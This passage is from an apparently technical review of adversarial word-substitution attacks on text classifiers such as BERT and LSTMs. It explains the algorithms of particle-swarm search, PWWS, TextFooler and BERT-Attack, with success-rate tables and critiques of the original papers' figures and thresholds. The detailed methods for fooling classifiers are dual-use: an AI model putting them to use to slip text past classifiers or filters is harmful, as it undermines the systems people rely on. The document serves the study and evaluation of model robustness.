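where t is the current round and T the maximum, 20. Early on, ω is close to 0.8, and the random velocities from the start persist, so the particles wander. Towards the end it approaches 0.2, and the best texts largely determine the velocity.

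The sigmoid function turns the velocity into a probability:

sigmoid(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

It gives 0.12 for v = −2, 0.5 for v = 0 and 0.88 for v = 2.

The values of I look reversed in the paper. The bracket gives −2 for a word that differs from both best texts, which makes the word less likely to change. It gives +2 for a word that already matches both, which has no effect because the word would only change into itself. With the two values exchanged, the rule draws particles towards the best texts, as Zang and colleagues intended. For example, at ω = 0.8, a word with velocity 0.5 that differs from both gets a new velocity of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, which gives it a 69% chance of changing. At ω = 0.2, the new velocity is 1.7 and the chance is 85%.

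At iteration t of T, a particle first moves towards its own best text with probability 0.8 − 0.6t/T, and then towards the swarm's best with probability 0.2 + 0.6t/T. In each move, each word switches to the one in the best text with probability sigmoid(v), which is similar to crossover with that text as a parent. The first probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles search around their own best texts first and gather around the swarm's best later. This delays the loss of diversity that makes crossover useless.

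Finally, the particle may mutate, which means that one of its words changes at random. If E is the number of words that differ from the original and D is the length of the text, the probability of mutation is

max(0, 1 − 2E/D).

The particle-swarm attack always mutates an unaltered text, has an 80% chance of mutating one with 10% of its words changed, and never mutates one with half of its words changed. The genetic attack mutates every child, regardless of how many words have already changed.

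### Results of the swarm attack

Zang and colleagues took their substitutes from HowNet, allowing a swap only between content words of the same part of speech that match in at least one sense. They attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. The datasets were IMDB, SNLI and SST-2, the two-label version of SST, whose sentences average 17 words. From each dataset they sampled 1,000 correctly classified texts of 10 to 100 words, and they rejected any result with more than 25% of its words changed. The swarm had 60 particles and ran for at most 20 rounds, the same size and limit as the genetic attack. The table shows success rates in per cent and includes a greedy attack that uses WordNet synonyms for comparison.

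| Victim | Attack | IMDB | SST-2 | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | Genetic attack of 2018 | 86.9 | 67.7 | 44.4 |
| BiLSTM | Greedy, WordNet | 87.2 | 73.3 | 57.7 |
| BiLSTM | Particle swarm, HowNet | 100.0 | 93.8 | 73.4 |
| BERT | Genetic attack of 2018 | 87.5 | 66.2 | 44.3 |
| BERT | Greedy, WordNet | 73.0 | 64.6 | 52.7 |
| BERT | Particle swarm, HowNet | 98.7 | 91.2 | 78.9 |

The swarm attack succeeded more often than the genetic attack in every comparison and changed fewer words. Against the BiLSTM on IMDB, it changed 3.7% of the words, compared with 9.8% for the genetic attack. Part of the advantage comes from using HowNet to find substitutes, but the swarm search also did better when it used the genetic attack's substitutes, succeeding on 96.9% of the IMDB reviews against the BiLSTM.

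Many of the swaps sound odd but preserve the meaning. In "happy to listen to them reading the phone book", "happy" became "jovial". Replacing "dog" with "canine" in a sentence about a dog on a leash changed the model's prediction from entailment to contradiction. The genetic attack did worse on one hostile review, changing "one of the worst films" to "one of the biggest films".

Human judges agreed with the original labels less often than the 2018 volunteers had. For each of 200 altered SST-2 sentences, three crowdworkers voted on whether it was positive or negative. Their verdict matched the original label for 70.5% of the sentences that had fooled the BiLSTM, 72.0% of those that had fooled BERT, and 90.0% of unaltered sentences. If the sample is representative, about 66% of the attacks on each classifier changed its answer and kept the sentiment, well below the headline success rates of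 93.8% and 91.2%. For the genetic attack, the verdict matched the original label for 65.5% of sentences against the BiLSTM and 74.5% against BERT, which is not significantly different from the swarm's results.

Zang and colleagues also loosened three settings in the genetic attack's Perturb step, raising the number of neighbours from 8 to 20, the distance limit from 0.5 to 1, and the number of candidates kept by the language-model filter from 4 to 10. These changes raised its success rate against the BiLSTM on SST-2 from 67.7% to 90.3%, almost as high as the particle-swarm attack's, but only 59.5% of the successful texts kept their original sentiment.

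Particle-swarm search also works with other sources of candidate words. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) combines it with replacements that a reader has to trace back to the original word through a chain of associations. The attack looks for short chains so that the text stays readable.

### Searching for fewer changes

Alzantot and colleagues wanted to change as few words as possible, but their fitness function contains only the probability of the target label. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, showed on four IMDB reviews that when a greedy search maximizes only this probability, the number of changed words climbs quickly and the similarity to the original drops as the probability rises.

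HydraText, an evolutionary attack, scores each text on how well it fools the victim classifier and how few words it changes, and breaks ties by sentence-encoder similarity. It discards a text if another is at least as good on both main scores and better on one. The population therefore holds at most one text for each number of changed words. In every round, HydraText picks one of these texts at random and makes three children: one with an extra swap, one with a swap undone, and one with a swap replaced by another.

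HydraText gives all texts that fool the victim the same top score, however confident the victim is in the wrong label. A success with four changed words therefore replaces one with six, and the search can keep improving after its first success, where the genetic attack would stop. HydraText doesn't use crossover, but it can escape the dead end described above by undoing a swap. In experiments on 44,237 texts, its success rates were competitive with those of five earlier attacks, including the genetic and swarm attacks, and its texts stayed closer to the originals.

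### The evolutionary attack of 2026

Researchers continue to adapt the 2018 algorithm, sometimes for other purposes. *Inv-Entropy* (2025) uses it to generate variants of a question, favoring parents close to the original, and measures how uncertain a language model is about its answer. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) uses the algorithm to attack explanations of a classifier's decisions. It limits the search to a population of 10 and 10 generations to save time, but the search still took about three and a half times as long as a greedy one.

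Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) attack classifiers with GAversary in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. GAversary stores each member of the population as a list of changes, such as "word 2: apples", instead of a full text. A child inherits each change from either parent with a probability of one half. Texts in the first generation have up to five changes each, compared with one in the 2018 attack.

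GAversary's main novelty is its mutation step. Perturb looks for neighbours of the word it replaces, whereas GAversary hides the word, estimates a vector for the gap from up to four words on either side, and takes the words closest to that vector as candidates. It then chooses between them using the victim's scores. The paper doesn't explain how GAversary computes the vector for the gap, and the counter-fitted vectors it uses have no built-in way to do this. GAversary doesn't restrict candidates by part of speech or similarity.

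Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE, which takes its substitutes from a masked language model, and A2T, which ranks words by gradient and uses counter-fitted neighbours. These are the victims' accuracies in per cent:

| Data | Victim | No attack | A2T | BAE | GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Convolutional network | 76.8 | 44.3 | 27.6 | 5.8 |
| MR | LSTM | 77.9 | 38.6 | 25.0 | 7.0 |
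| MR | BERT | 84.2 | 59.8 | 36.5 | 19.5 |
| AG News | Convolutional network | 91.6 | 82.2 | 73.9 | 56.9 |
| AG News | LSTM | 91.6 | 77.5 | 73.5 | 62.1 |
| AG News | BERT | 95.1 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 73.2 |

GAversary lowered accuracy the most in every row, but BERT was much more robust on news than on film reviews. The accuracies correspond to success rates of 77% on MR and 23% on AG News. GAversary also changed about 21% of the words on MR, compared with 11% to 14% for BAE and A2T. Those two attacks restrict substitutions by part of speech and similarity, so GAversary's lead may be due as much to its looser constraints as to its evolutionary search. The paper does not test the 2018 genetic attack or the swarm attack, so it does not measure the benefit of the new mutation.

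It is also unclear how much computation GAversary needs. The paper's text gives a population of 60 and 20 generations, while its table of settings gives a population of 20 and 30 generations. Against the convolutional network on MR, GAversary averaged only 92 queries per text. Yet even with the smaller population, five mutations per candidate text require 100 mutations before the first generation is complete, and each mutation compares several candidates by their effect on the victim model. The reported count is plausible only if the program reused many stored results.

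Some of GAversary's swaps are good, such as "final frontier" to "ultimate frontier" and "unclear" to "nebulous", but others are poor, such as "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping" and "over the screen" to "over per screen". All three attacks also replaced names, for example swapping Melbourne for other Australian cities, because city names occur in similar contexts. Singh and colleagues suggest detecting names and leaving them unchanged.

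## Greedy attacks that rank words by importance: PWWS and TextFooler

Unlike the genetic and swarm attacks, a greedy attack keeps only one version of the text and never undoes a swap. It has to choose words carefully because even a swap with little effect on the victim makes the text less like the original. PWWS and TextFooler, two greedy attacks from 2019, first measure how much the victim's confidence depends on each word, then use this to choose which words to replace. Both need score-based access, and PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet.

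### How PWWS orders its swaps

PWWS stands for "probability weighted word saliency". Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, measure two things about each word wᵢ of a text x with the correct label y. The saliency is the confidence that the victim loses when the attacker replaces the word with "unknown", a token outside the victim's vocabulary:

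Sᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ set to "unknown").

For the gain, the attacker tries every substitute for the word and keeps the one that lowers the victim's confidence most, wᵢ*:

Gᵢ = P(y | x) − P(y | x with wᵢ* in place of wᵢ).

The score multiplies the two, after a softmax has turned the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1:

Hᵢ = softmax(S)ᵢ × Gᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = e^(Sᵢ) / (e^(S₁) + … + e^(Sₙ)).

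PWWS sorts the words by H, makes the swaps in that order, and stops when the label changes. It calculates all the scores on the original text, so the order and the substitutes stay fixed as it makes the swaps.

In practice, the gain matters much more than the saliency. Each saliency is the same starting probability minus another probability, so two saliencies in the same text can differ by at most 1, and the largest softmax weight is at most e (about 2.72) times the smallest. Gains can differ by a factor of a hundred. In a long review, where no single word affects the prediction much, the weights are almost equal and PWWS ranks words almost entirely by gain.

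PWWS needs many queries for long texts. Before its first swap, it queries the classifier once for each word to measure saliency and once for every substitute of every word.

### Synonyms and names

WordNet has few synonyms for the names of people, places and organisations. PWWS therefore adds one more candidate for each name, the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the correct label. The sentence stays grammatical, but the facts change, and the new name probably appears in the victim's training data only with other labels.

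The attacker needs the whole dataset with its correct labels to find such names, so the TextAttack library leaves the name swaps out of its version of PWWS. Results from the library may therefore understate how well the original attack works. The library's version also doesn't check sentence similarity or part of speech. It only skips stop words (common words such as "the") and avoids changing a word twice.

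In one hostile film review, PWWS changed only the rating, replacing "1/10" with "7" in "i gave this movie 1/10". The victim classifier labelled the review negative with 82.77% confidence before the change and positive with 89.77% confidence after it. PWWS probably treated the number as a type of name and swapped it for another, because "7" isn't a synonym of "1/10". Ren and colleagues present this as a successful attack with a single change. The reviewer still tells people not to watch the film in the rest of the review, but a rating of 7 is real evidence that the reviewer liked it.

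Other successful one-word substitutions vary in how well they preserve meaning. Changing "nuclear" to "atomic" switched the classifier's label for a news item from science and technology to world news without changing the item's meaning. Changing "funny" to "laughable" switched the label of a favourable review to negative, but "laughable" is often an insult. In "This is a great show", PWWS replaced "great" with "big", a synonym for a different sense of "great".

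### What PWWS achieved

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with simpler attacks that draw on the same synonyms. One replaces words with random synonyms until the label changes. Two others choose the most damaging synonym for each word, one going through the text from left to right and the other in order of saliency. The table gives the victim models' accuracy in per cent, with the perturbed-word rate of PWWS in the last column.

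| Data | Victim | No attack | Random synonyms | Left to right | By saliency | PWWS | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional | 86.55 | 45.36 | 10.00 | 9.64 | 5.50 | 3.81 |
| IMDB | BiLSTM | 84.86 | 37.79 | 3.57 | 3.93 | 2.00 | 3.38 |
| AG News | Convolutional, characters | 89.70 | 67.80 | 58.50 | 62.45 | 56.30 | 18.93 |
| AG News | Convolutional, words | 90.56 | 74.13 | 60.70 | 59.70 | 56.72 | 16.76 |
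| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 92.00 | 74.50 | 62.50 | 62.50 | 53.00 | 35.10 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Convolutional, words | 96.01 | 82.09 | 69.15 | 66.67 | 57.71 | 25.43 |

Most of the drop in accuracy comes from the choice of synonym. When words were replaced in reading order, using the most damaging synonyms instead of random ones lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB by 35 points. Switching to the PWWS order lowered it by another 4.5 points. Ordering words by saliency alone was barely better than reading order, and it was worse against two of the six victim models.

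The order had a larger effect on the number of changes. Against the same network, the left-to-right attack changed 15.06% of the words, or about 49 in a review of average length, while PWWS changed only 3.81%, or about 12. But against the BiLSTM the rates were 4.34% and 3.38%, so a good order doesn't always reduce the number of changes much.

Ren and colleagues also tested a white-box attack that used the gradient to choose among the synonyms. It left the convolutional network with 37.43% accuracy on IMDB, far more than the left-to-right attack did, so querying the model with each synonym worked better than estimating the synonym's effect from the gradient.

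On news items and questions, PWWS succeeded only about 40% of the time, although it changed many more words. Ren and colleagues note that the attack is less effective when there are more than two categories.

Six workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, classified 100 original and 100 altered texts for each of three victim classifiers. Their accuracy fell from 98% to 93% on the first set of film reviews and from 93% to 88% on the second. With so few texts, these drops could be due to chance, but they are also consistent with a few swaps having changed the reviews' actual sentiment. The workers also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that a machine had modified each text. The average rose from 1.80 to 2.50 for the first set of reviews.

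The workers labeled 63.9% of the original news items and 58.0% of the altered ones correctly. The classifier still labeled 69.0% of the altered items correctly, so the workers' answers are a weak check on whether those items kept their correct labels.

### How TextFooler works

TextFooler ranks all the words before it tries any substitutes. Jin and colleagues delete each word in turn and record the victim's scores. Write F_Y(X) for the score of the correct label Y on the text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the victim still predicts Y without w, the importance of w is the loss of confidence:

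I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion changes the prediction to another label Z, the formula adds the confidence that Z has gained:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

The extra term can change the order only when there are three or more classes. With two, it just doubles the loss for words whose deletion flips the label, and those words already have larger losses than all the others. Suppose a victim model with three classes gives a news item scores of 0.60 for sports, 0.25 for business and 0.15 for world news. Deleting "transfer" changes these to 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, and deleting "club" changes them to 0.38, 0.32 and 0.30. Deleting "club" lowers the sports score more, by 0.22 compared with 0.18. But "transfer" ranks higher, at 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40, because deleting it flips the label to business and so adds the 0.22 rise in the business score.

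The attack then removes stop words from the ranking. According to TextAttack, the list in the released code includes "not", "never" and "without", so TextFooler can't reverse a sentence by replacing its negation. It takes the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. List the word's 50 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted vectors and drop any with a cosine similarity below a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.7.
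2. Keep only the candidates with the same part of speech as the original word.
3. Put each candidate into the text, and drop it if the sentence-encoder similarity is too low.
4. Query the victim with each remaining candidate. If any of them change the label, choose the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stop. If none do, choose the one that leaves the least confidence in the correct label, provided that it lowers the current confidence, and go on to the next word.

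TextFooler applies the preference for similarity in step 4 only to the final swap. For each earlier swap, it picks the candidate that passes the filters and most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. In the published algorithm, step 3 compares each new text with the current version, not the original, so after a dozen swaps the text can be less similar to the original than the threshold suggests.

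### A sentence that the two attacks rank differently

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a victim model with two classes gives the review "A funny film with real heart" a 0.75 probability of being positive. To compare only the rankings, we assume that both attacks have the same substitutes, that deleting a word has the same effect as setting it to "unknown", and that the effects of several swaps add up.

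| Word | Confidence lost without it | TextFooler importance | Best substitute | Gain | Softmax weight | PWWS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.30 | 0.60 | amusing | 0.05 | 0.203 | 0.010 |
| heart | 0.20 | 0.20 | spirit | 0.12 | 0.184 | 0.022 |
| real | 0.06 | 0.06 | actual | 0.04 | 0.160 | 0.006 |
| film | 0.02 | 0.02 | flick | 0.20 | 0.153 | 0.031 |
| A, with | 0.00 | 0.00 | none | – | 0.150 each | 0 |

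TextFooler starts with "funny". Deleting it lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.75 to 0.45, and because this flips the label, the importance formula counts the loss of 0.30 twice. But the best substitute, "amusing", is also praise, so the swap only lowers the probability to 0.70. Replacing "heart", "real" and "film" then lowers it to 0.58, 0.54 and 0.34, and the label changes on the fourth swap.

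PWWS first replaces "film" with "flick". The word "film" has little effect on the victim model's prediction, but suppose that "flick" appeared mostly in hostile reviews in the training data. The swap then lowers the probability to 0.55. A second swap, from "heart" to "spirit", lowers it to 0.43 and changes the label.

TextFooler's ranking is wrong here because it ignores the substitutes. Ranking this way can save queries, since TextFooler tests substitutes only for the words it reaches. It reaches all four content words in this sentence and saves no queries, but in a long review it can skip these tests for most of the text.

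The assumption about deletion is fairly safe. A GitHub user noticed that TextFooler's code replaces words with a marker for unknown words, much like PWWS, instead of deleting them as the paper describes. The reply was that tests of deletion and replacement had shown no obvious difference.

### How far TextFooler lowered accuracy

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. One dataset contained real and fake news articles with an average length of 885 words. The table shows accuracy in per cent, along with the perturbed-word rate and the average number of queries for BERT.

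| Data | BERT, no attack | BERT, attacked | Words changed | Queries | Convolutional, attacked | LSTM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9 | 827 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Fake news | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 | 15.9 | 16.4 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 | – | – |
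| MultiNLI, matched | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 78 | – | – |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 82.1 | 8.3 | 14.6 | 86 | – | – |

BERT resisted better than the convolutional network and the LSTM on all five classification datasets, though it still misclassified at least four in five texts under attack. It had no clear advantage on entailment, where its accuracy under attack on SNLI was 4.0%, compared with 3.5% and 5.1% for two older networks, InferSent and ESIM. SNLI hypotheses are so short that a perturbed-word rate of 18.5% usually means one or two changed words.

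The fake-news classifiers kept the most accuracy under attack. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a classifier label real articles as fake, but much harder to make it label fake articles as real.

The news results also show that having more than two categories doesn't alone protect a classifier. On AG News, a convolutional network kept 56.72% accuracy under PWWS, but a similar one kept only 1.5% under TextFooler. This comparison is indirect, because Jin and colleagues didn't test PWWS and the two networks differ in details. A likely reason for the gap is that TextFooler can try up to 50 neighbours for a word, whereas PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet, which often has only a few.

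Jin and colleagues compare TextFooler with three other attacks. On SNLI, TextFooler succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 70.0% for the genetic attack, and on Yelp 97.8%, compared with 74.8% for an earlier greedy attack. But the figures for the genetic attack come from Alzantot and colleagues, who used their own victim models and limited the share of words that could be changed, which Jin and colleagues did not. In *TextFool*, an earlier draft of the paper, Jin and colleagues called the comparison indirect, but they omitted that caution from the published version.

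In the published paper, BERT's accuracy on Yelp falls from 97.0% to 6.6% in a table but from 95.6% to 6.8% in the text. The figures in the text come from the draft.

Retraining on altered texts gave BERT only a little protection. Jin and colleagues added altered training texts that had fooled BERT to its training set, then attacked again. After-attack accuracy rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, and the attack had to change more words (21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR). Ren and colleagues added up to 4,000 texts altered by PWWS to a convolutional network's training data, and the network became more accurate on both altered and unaltered reviews.

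### What the ranking and the similarity filter contribute

To test the ranking, Jin and colleagues chose words in random order but kept the share of words perturbed and the rest of the attack the same. BERT's accuracy after the attack was then 68.3% instead of 11.5% on MR, 80.8% instead of 12.5% on AG News, and 59.2% instead of 4.0% on SNLI.

These gaps are far larger than the 4.5 points between reading order and PWWS on IMDB. This is probably because Ren and colleagues let every attack continue until the label changed, while the random version of TextFooler could change only a fixed number of words, about three in an MR sentence. Three randomly chosen words will often not include the ones that matter, but an attack with no such limit will eventually reach them. The experiments suggest that ranking mainly reduces the number of words an attack has to change.

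The allowance may also exaggerate the benefit of ranking. The full attack changes 16.7% of words on average, and it can change more words in a difficult sentence than in an easy one. Jin and colleagues don't say whether the random version could do the same.

Removing the sentence-similarity filter had a much smaller effect:

| | MR | IMDB | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-attack accuracy with the filter | 11.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
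| After-attack accuracy without it | 6.2 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 7.9 |
| Average similarity with the filter | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Average similarity without it | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The filter does remove some absurd substitutes. In a sentence that calls computer-animated faces "very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the filter and with "diction" when it didn't. "Diction" is a noun, so the part-of-speech filter should have removed it anyway.

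Jin and colleagues also found that the similarity score falls almost linearly as the perturbed-word rate rises. The rate accounted for 94% of the variation in similarity on the classification datasets and 97% on the entailment datasets. They took this as support for both measures. But if the rate predicts the score this well, a dataset's average score adds little information about whether the substitutes were good.

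### Human ratings and typical errors

Two native English speakers judged 100 altered MR sentences that Jin and colleagues had made against the LSTM, and 100 altered SNLI sentences made against BERT. They rated grammar from 1 to 5 and similarity to the original as 1 (similar), 0.5 (ambiguous) or 0 (dissimilar). They also classified the original and altered texts, which gives the rate of label agreement. The published ratings are much better than those in the draft:

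| | MR, draft | MR, published | SNLI, draft | SNLI, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar of the originals | 4.22 | 4.22 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Grammar of the altered texts | 3.31 | 4.01 | 3.91 | 4.27 |
| Similarity | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Label agreement | 83% | 92% | 72% | 85% |

The automatic results in the two versions are identical except for BERT on Yelp, so the attack probably produced much the same texts both times. The published paper doesn't explain why the ratings improved. In the draft, the judges gave the correct label to 68% of the original SNLI pairs and only 51% of the altered ones, which suggests that some of TextFooler's successes on SNLI changed the correct answer or made it unclear. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, other raters gave TextFooler an average of 3.28 out of 5 for preserving meaning, where 4 means "agree".

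One example in the published TextFooler paper seems to have its original and adversarial versions swapped. The text labelled as the original contains "cuts to the knot" and "face your scares", while the text labelled as the attack contains "cuts to the core" and "face your fears". Jin and colleagues cite "the big metaphorical wave", from the second version, as an example of TextFooler's smooth output, but the film reviewer probably wrote that phrase.

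Jin and colleagues describe three types of error:

- The substitute fits a different sense of the word. "One man shows the ransom money to the other" became "One man testify the ransom money to the other".
- The substitute breaks the grammar. A man who "is biking" became a man who "is motorcycle", and in the draft a boy "sitting still" became a boy "sitting anymore".
- The substitute changes a detail that matters for the task. If the premise mentions a kid with a red hat who is running, then "a kid is running" follows from it. "A girl is running" does not, so the correct label changes from entailment to neutral.

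The third type is the most serious for the reported success rates, since the victim model's new label may be correct. It also occurs outside entailment. A GitHub user who went through the published attacks on MR found a hostile sentence in which "just unthinkable" had become "just imaginable". The two words are antonyms, but the attack used one as a synonym for the other, and the new label was counted as a success. In another MR review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". "Motorbike" relies on the wrong sense of "ride", and "baffling" turns praise into criticism.

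### The thresholds in the released code

Others could find such errors because Jin and colleagues released their materials. These include the code, the trained victim models, the test texts and the altered texts, according to the project description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software.

Jin and colleagues give 0.7 as TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute, in both the preprint and the published version, but their published results probably used 0.5. A comment in TextAttack's version of the attack gives 0.5, based on an analysis of the released code and some empirical results. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* also gives 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the genetic attack. These two sources aren't independent, since Morris and Lifland worked on both. A minimum of 0.5 allows the vectors of a word and its substitute to be up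 to 60 degrees apart, whereas 0.7 would allow about 46.

A mistake in the sentence filter has the opposite effect. The usual formula for angular similarity is 1 − θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. According to TextAttack, the code leaves out the division by π and requires 1 − θ to be at least 0.5. This limits the angle to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, where the correct formula would have allowed 90. On the correct scale the threshold is

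1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841.

This is probably where the minimum similarity of 0.84 in Li and colleagues' comparison of defences comes from.

The filter also checks less of the text than the paper implies. TextAttack's version compares a window of 15 words and skips the check for shorter texts. Most SNLI hypotheses are shorter than that, so they would pass whatever word was substituted. Jin and colleagues attributed the filter's small effect on SNLI to the encoder, which they consider less sensitive to changes in short sentences. If their own program also skips short texts, the skipped check would be a simpler explanation.

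The part-of-speech filter is also looser than the paper describes. TextAttack's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other, and a user asked in a 2020 GitHub issue why TextFooler's original code does too. Jin and colleagues attributed the "motorcycle" error to "biking", which can be a noun or a verb, but a filter that lets nouns and verbs replace each other would have allowed the swap even if it had tagged both words correctly. All these settings affect the success rate, which fell from over 80% to under 20% when *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tightened the limits on meaning and grammar.

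## Substitutes from a masked language model: BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE

WordNet and the counter-fitted vectors give the same substitutes for a word whatever sentence it appears in. "Poor" has several senses, so a fixed list may offer "broke" for "The restaurant service was poor", where "terrible" would fit better. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) use this example in *BAE* to argue for taking substitutes from a masked language model. The model's predictions depend on the whole sentence, so "broke" should get a low probability next to "restaurant service", and the attacker doesn't have to work out which sense of "poor" the writer meant.

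A masked language model can propose antonyms as substitutes, because they often fit the context as well as synonyms do. For "good" in "the food was good", BERT may propose "bad". Three attacks from 2020, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, take their candidates from a masked language model and deal with this problem in different ways. All three are greedy and need score-based access to the classifier.

### Hiding the word or leaving it visible

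Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, illustrate the problem with hiding the word to be replaced, using the sentence "I like the cat." If the attacker hides "cat", the remaining words don't indicate which animal the sentence was about, and "dog" fits just as well. BERT-Attack therefore leaves the word in place and takes the model's predictions for that position, so the predictions can also draw on the original word. This is also faster, because one pass through BERT gives predictions for every position, whereas hiding the words one at a time takes a pass for each.

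Li, Ma and colleagues cite earlier research on lexical substitution, the task of finding words that can replace a given word in a sentence. But according to *LexSubCon* (2021), in the experiments they cite, setting random coordinates of the word's vector to zero worked better than either hiding the word or leaving it intact. *Unsupervised Lexical Substitution with Decontextualised Embeddings* (2022) adds that this method helped on one benchmark and not on another. There is better support for showing the word than for hiding it. In *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* (2020), BERT's substitutes improved by several percent when the model was given the word.

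### How BERT-Attack works

BERT-Attack measures a word's importance as the drop in the correct label's score when the word is hidden, much like saliency in PWWS. The attack then goes through these steps:

1. Rank the words by importance and keep only the top share. According to TextAttack, which got its settings from one of the paper's authors, the limit was 40% of the words for most datasets.
2. Run BERT once on the original text and take its K most probable predictions at each position, with K set to 48.
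3. For the most important word, drop any candidates that are stop words. On sentiment tasks, also drop antonyms.
4. Try each remaining candidate on the victim and stop at the first one that changes the label. If none does, keep the one that most lowers the correct label's score and go on to the next word.

When several candidates would change the label, TextFooler chooses the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, whereas BERT-Attack takes the first it finds. BERT-Attack also generates its candidates only once, from the original sentence, so a candidate may no longer fit once the attack has replaced neighbouring words.

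The antonym filter works only on sentiment tasks, so "rise" could still become "fall" in a news item. Even on sentiment tasks, it wouldn't stop "cat" from becoming "dog", because they aren't antonyms.

BERT-Attack needs extra steps to replace rare words, because BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and splits other words into pieces. For example, "embeddings" becomes "em", "bed", "ding" and "s". BERT makes K predictions for each piece, which gives K^t combinations for a word of t pieces. BERT-Attack ranks these combinations by perplexity and keeps the best K. With K = 48, a word of two pieces has 2,304 combinations and a word of four has 5.3 million.

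Without this step, the attack has to skip split words, and the victim's accuracy after the attack rises from 5.1% to 7.1% on Yelp and from 11.9% to 14.7% on MultiNLI. Handling split words added only 1.8 seconds per IMDB review, so the program can't have scored millions of combinations often.

### What BERT-Attack achieved

Li, Ma and colleagues attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from each dataset. They attacked the hypothesis and the premise separately on the entailment datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the perturbed-word rate and the number of queries for BERT-Attack.

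| Data | No attack | BERT-Attack | Words changed | Queries | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 97.8 | 15.5 | 1.1 | 1,558 | 19.3 |
| Yelp | 95.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 273 | 6.6 |
| IMDB | 90.9 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 454 | 13.6 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 213 | 12.5 |
| SNLI, hypothesis | 89.4 | 7.4 | 12.4 | 16 | 4.0 |
| SNLI, premise | 89.4 | 16.1 | 9.3 | 30 | 20.8 |
| MultiNLI matched, hypothesis | 85.1 | 7.9 | 8.8 | 19 | 9.6 |
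| MultiNLI matched, premise | 85.1 | 11.9 | 7.9 | 44 | 25.3 |

On the four classification datasets, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only a little more than TextFooler, but it changed fewer words. In an average IMDB review, it changed nine or ten words and used 454 queries, compared with about 13 words and 1,134 queries for TextFooler. In an average fake-news article, it changed about ten words, while TextFooler changed about 104.

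The query counts for SNLI hypotheses are surprisingly low. An average hypothesis has eight words, and ranking them takes about eight queries. That leaves about eight for testing substitutes, although each word can have up to 48. One of BERT's first few suggestions was therefore usually enough to change the classifier's prediction. In such a short sentence, the substitution may well have changed the correct label too.

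A larger victim model was hardly more robust. BERT-large has about three times as many parameters as BERT-base, but the attack still reduced its accuracy from 98.2% to 12.4% on IMDB and from 97.9% to 8.2% on Yelp.

Li, Ma and colleagues also tested the ranking on MultiNLI. Taking the words in random order raised the victim's accuracy after the attack from 7.9% to 20.2%, and the share of words changed from 8.8% to 12.2%. Starting with the least important words still reduced accuracy to 27.2%, with 15.0% of the words changed. These gaps are much smaller than in the corresponding test of TextFooler, where the random version was limited to a fixed number of words. This supports the view that ranking mainly reduces the number of changes.

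### The number of candidates and the similarity threshold

The success rate rises with K, the number of candidates per word, while the average sentence-encoder similarity drops by less than 2%. Li, Ma and colleagues conclude that the extra candidates are reasonable too, but the encoder compares whole texts, so one bad substitute barely changes the score of a long review. They also tried dropping improbable candidates, which saved only 14 queries per IMDB review and raised the classifier's accuracy under attack from 11.4% to 12.4%.

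The paper mentions a minimum similarity but doesn't give its value. The author told TextAttack's developers that the filter was applied to the finished texts, with a threshold of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI. TextAttack uses 0.2 for all datasets. At that setting the vectors of the two texts can be up to 78 degrees apart, so the filter probably rejects very little.

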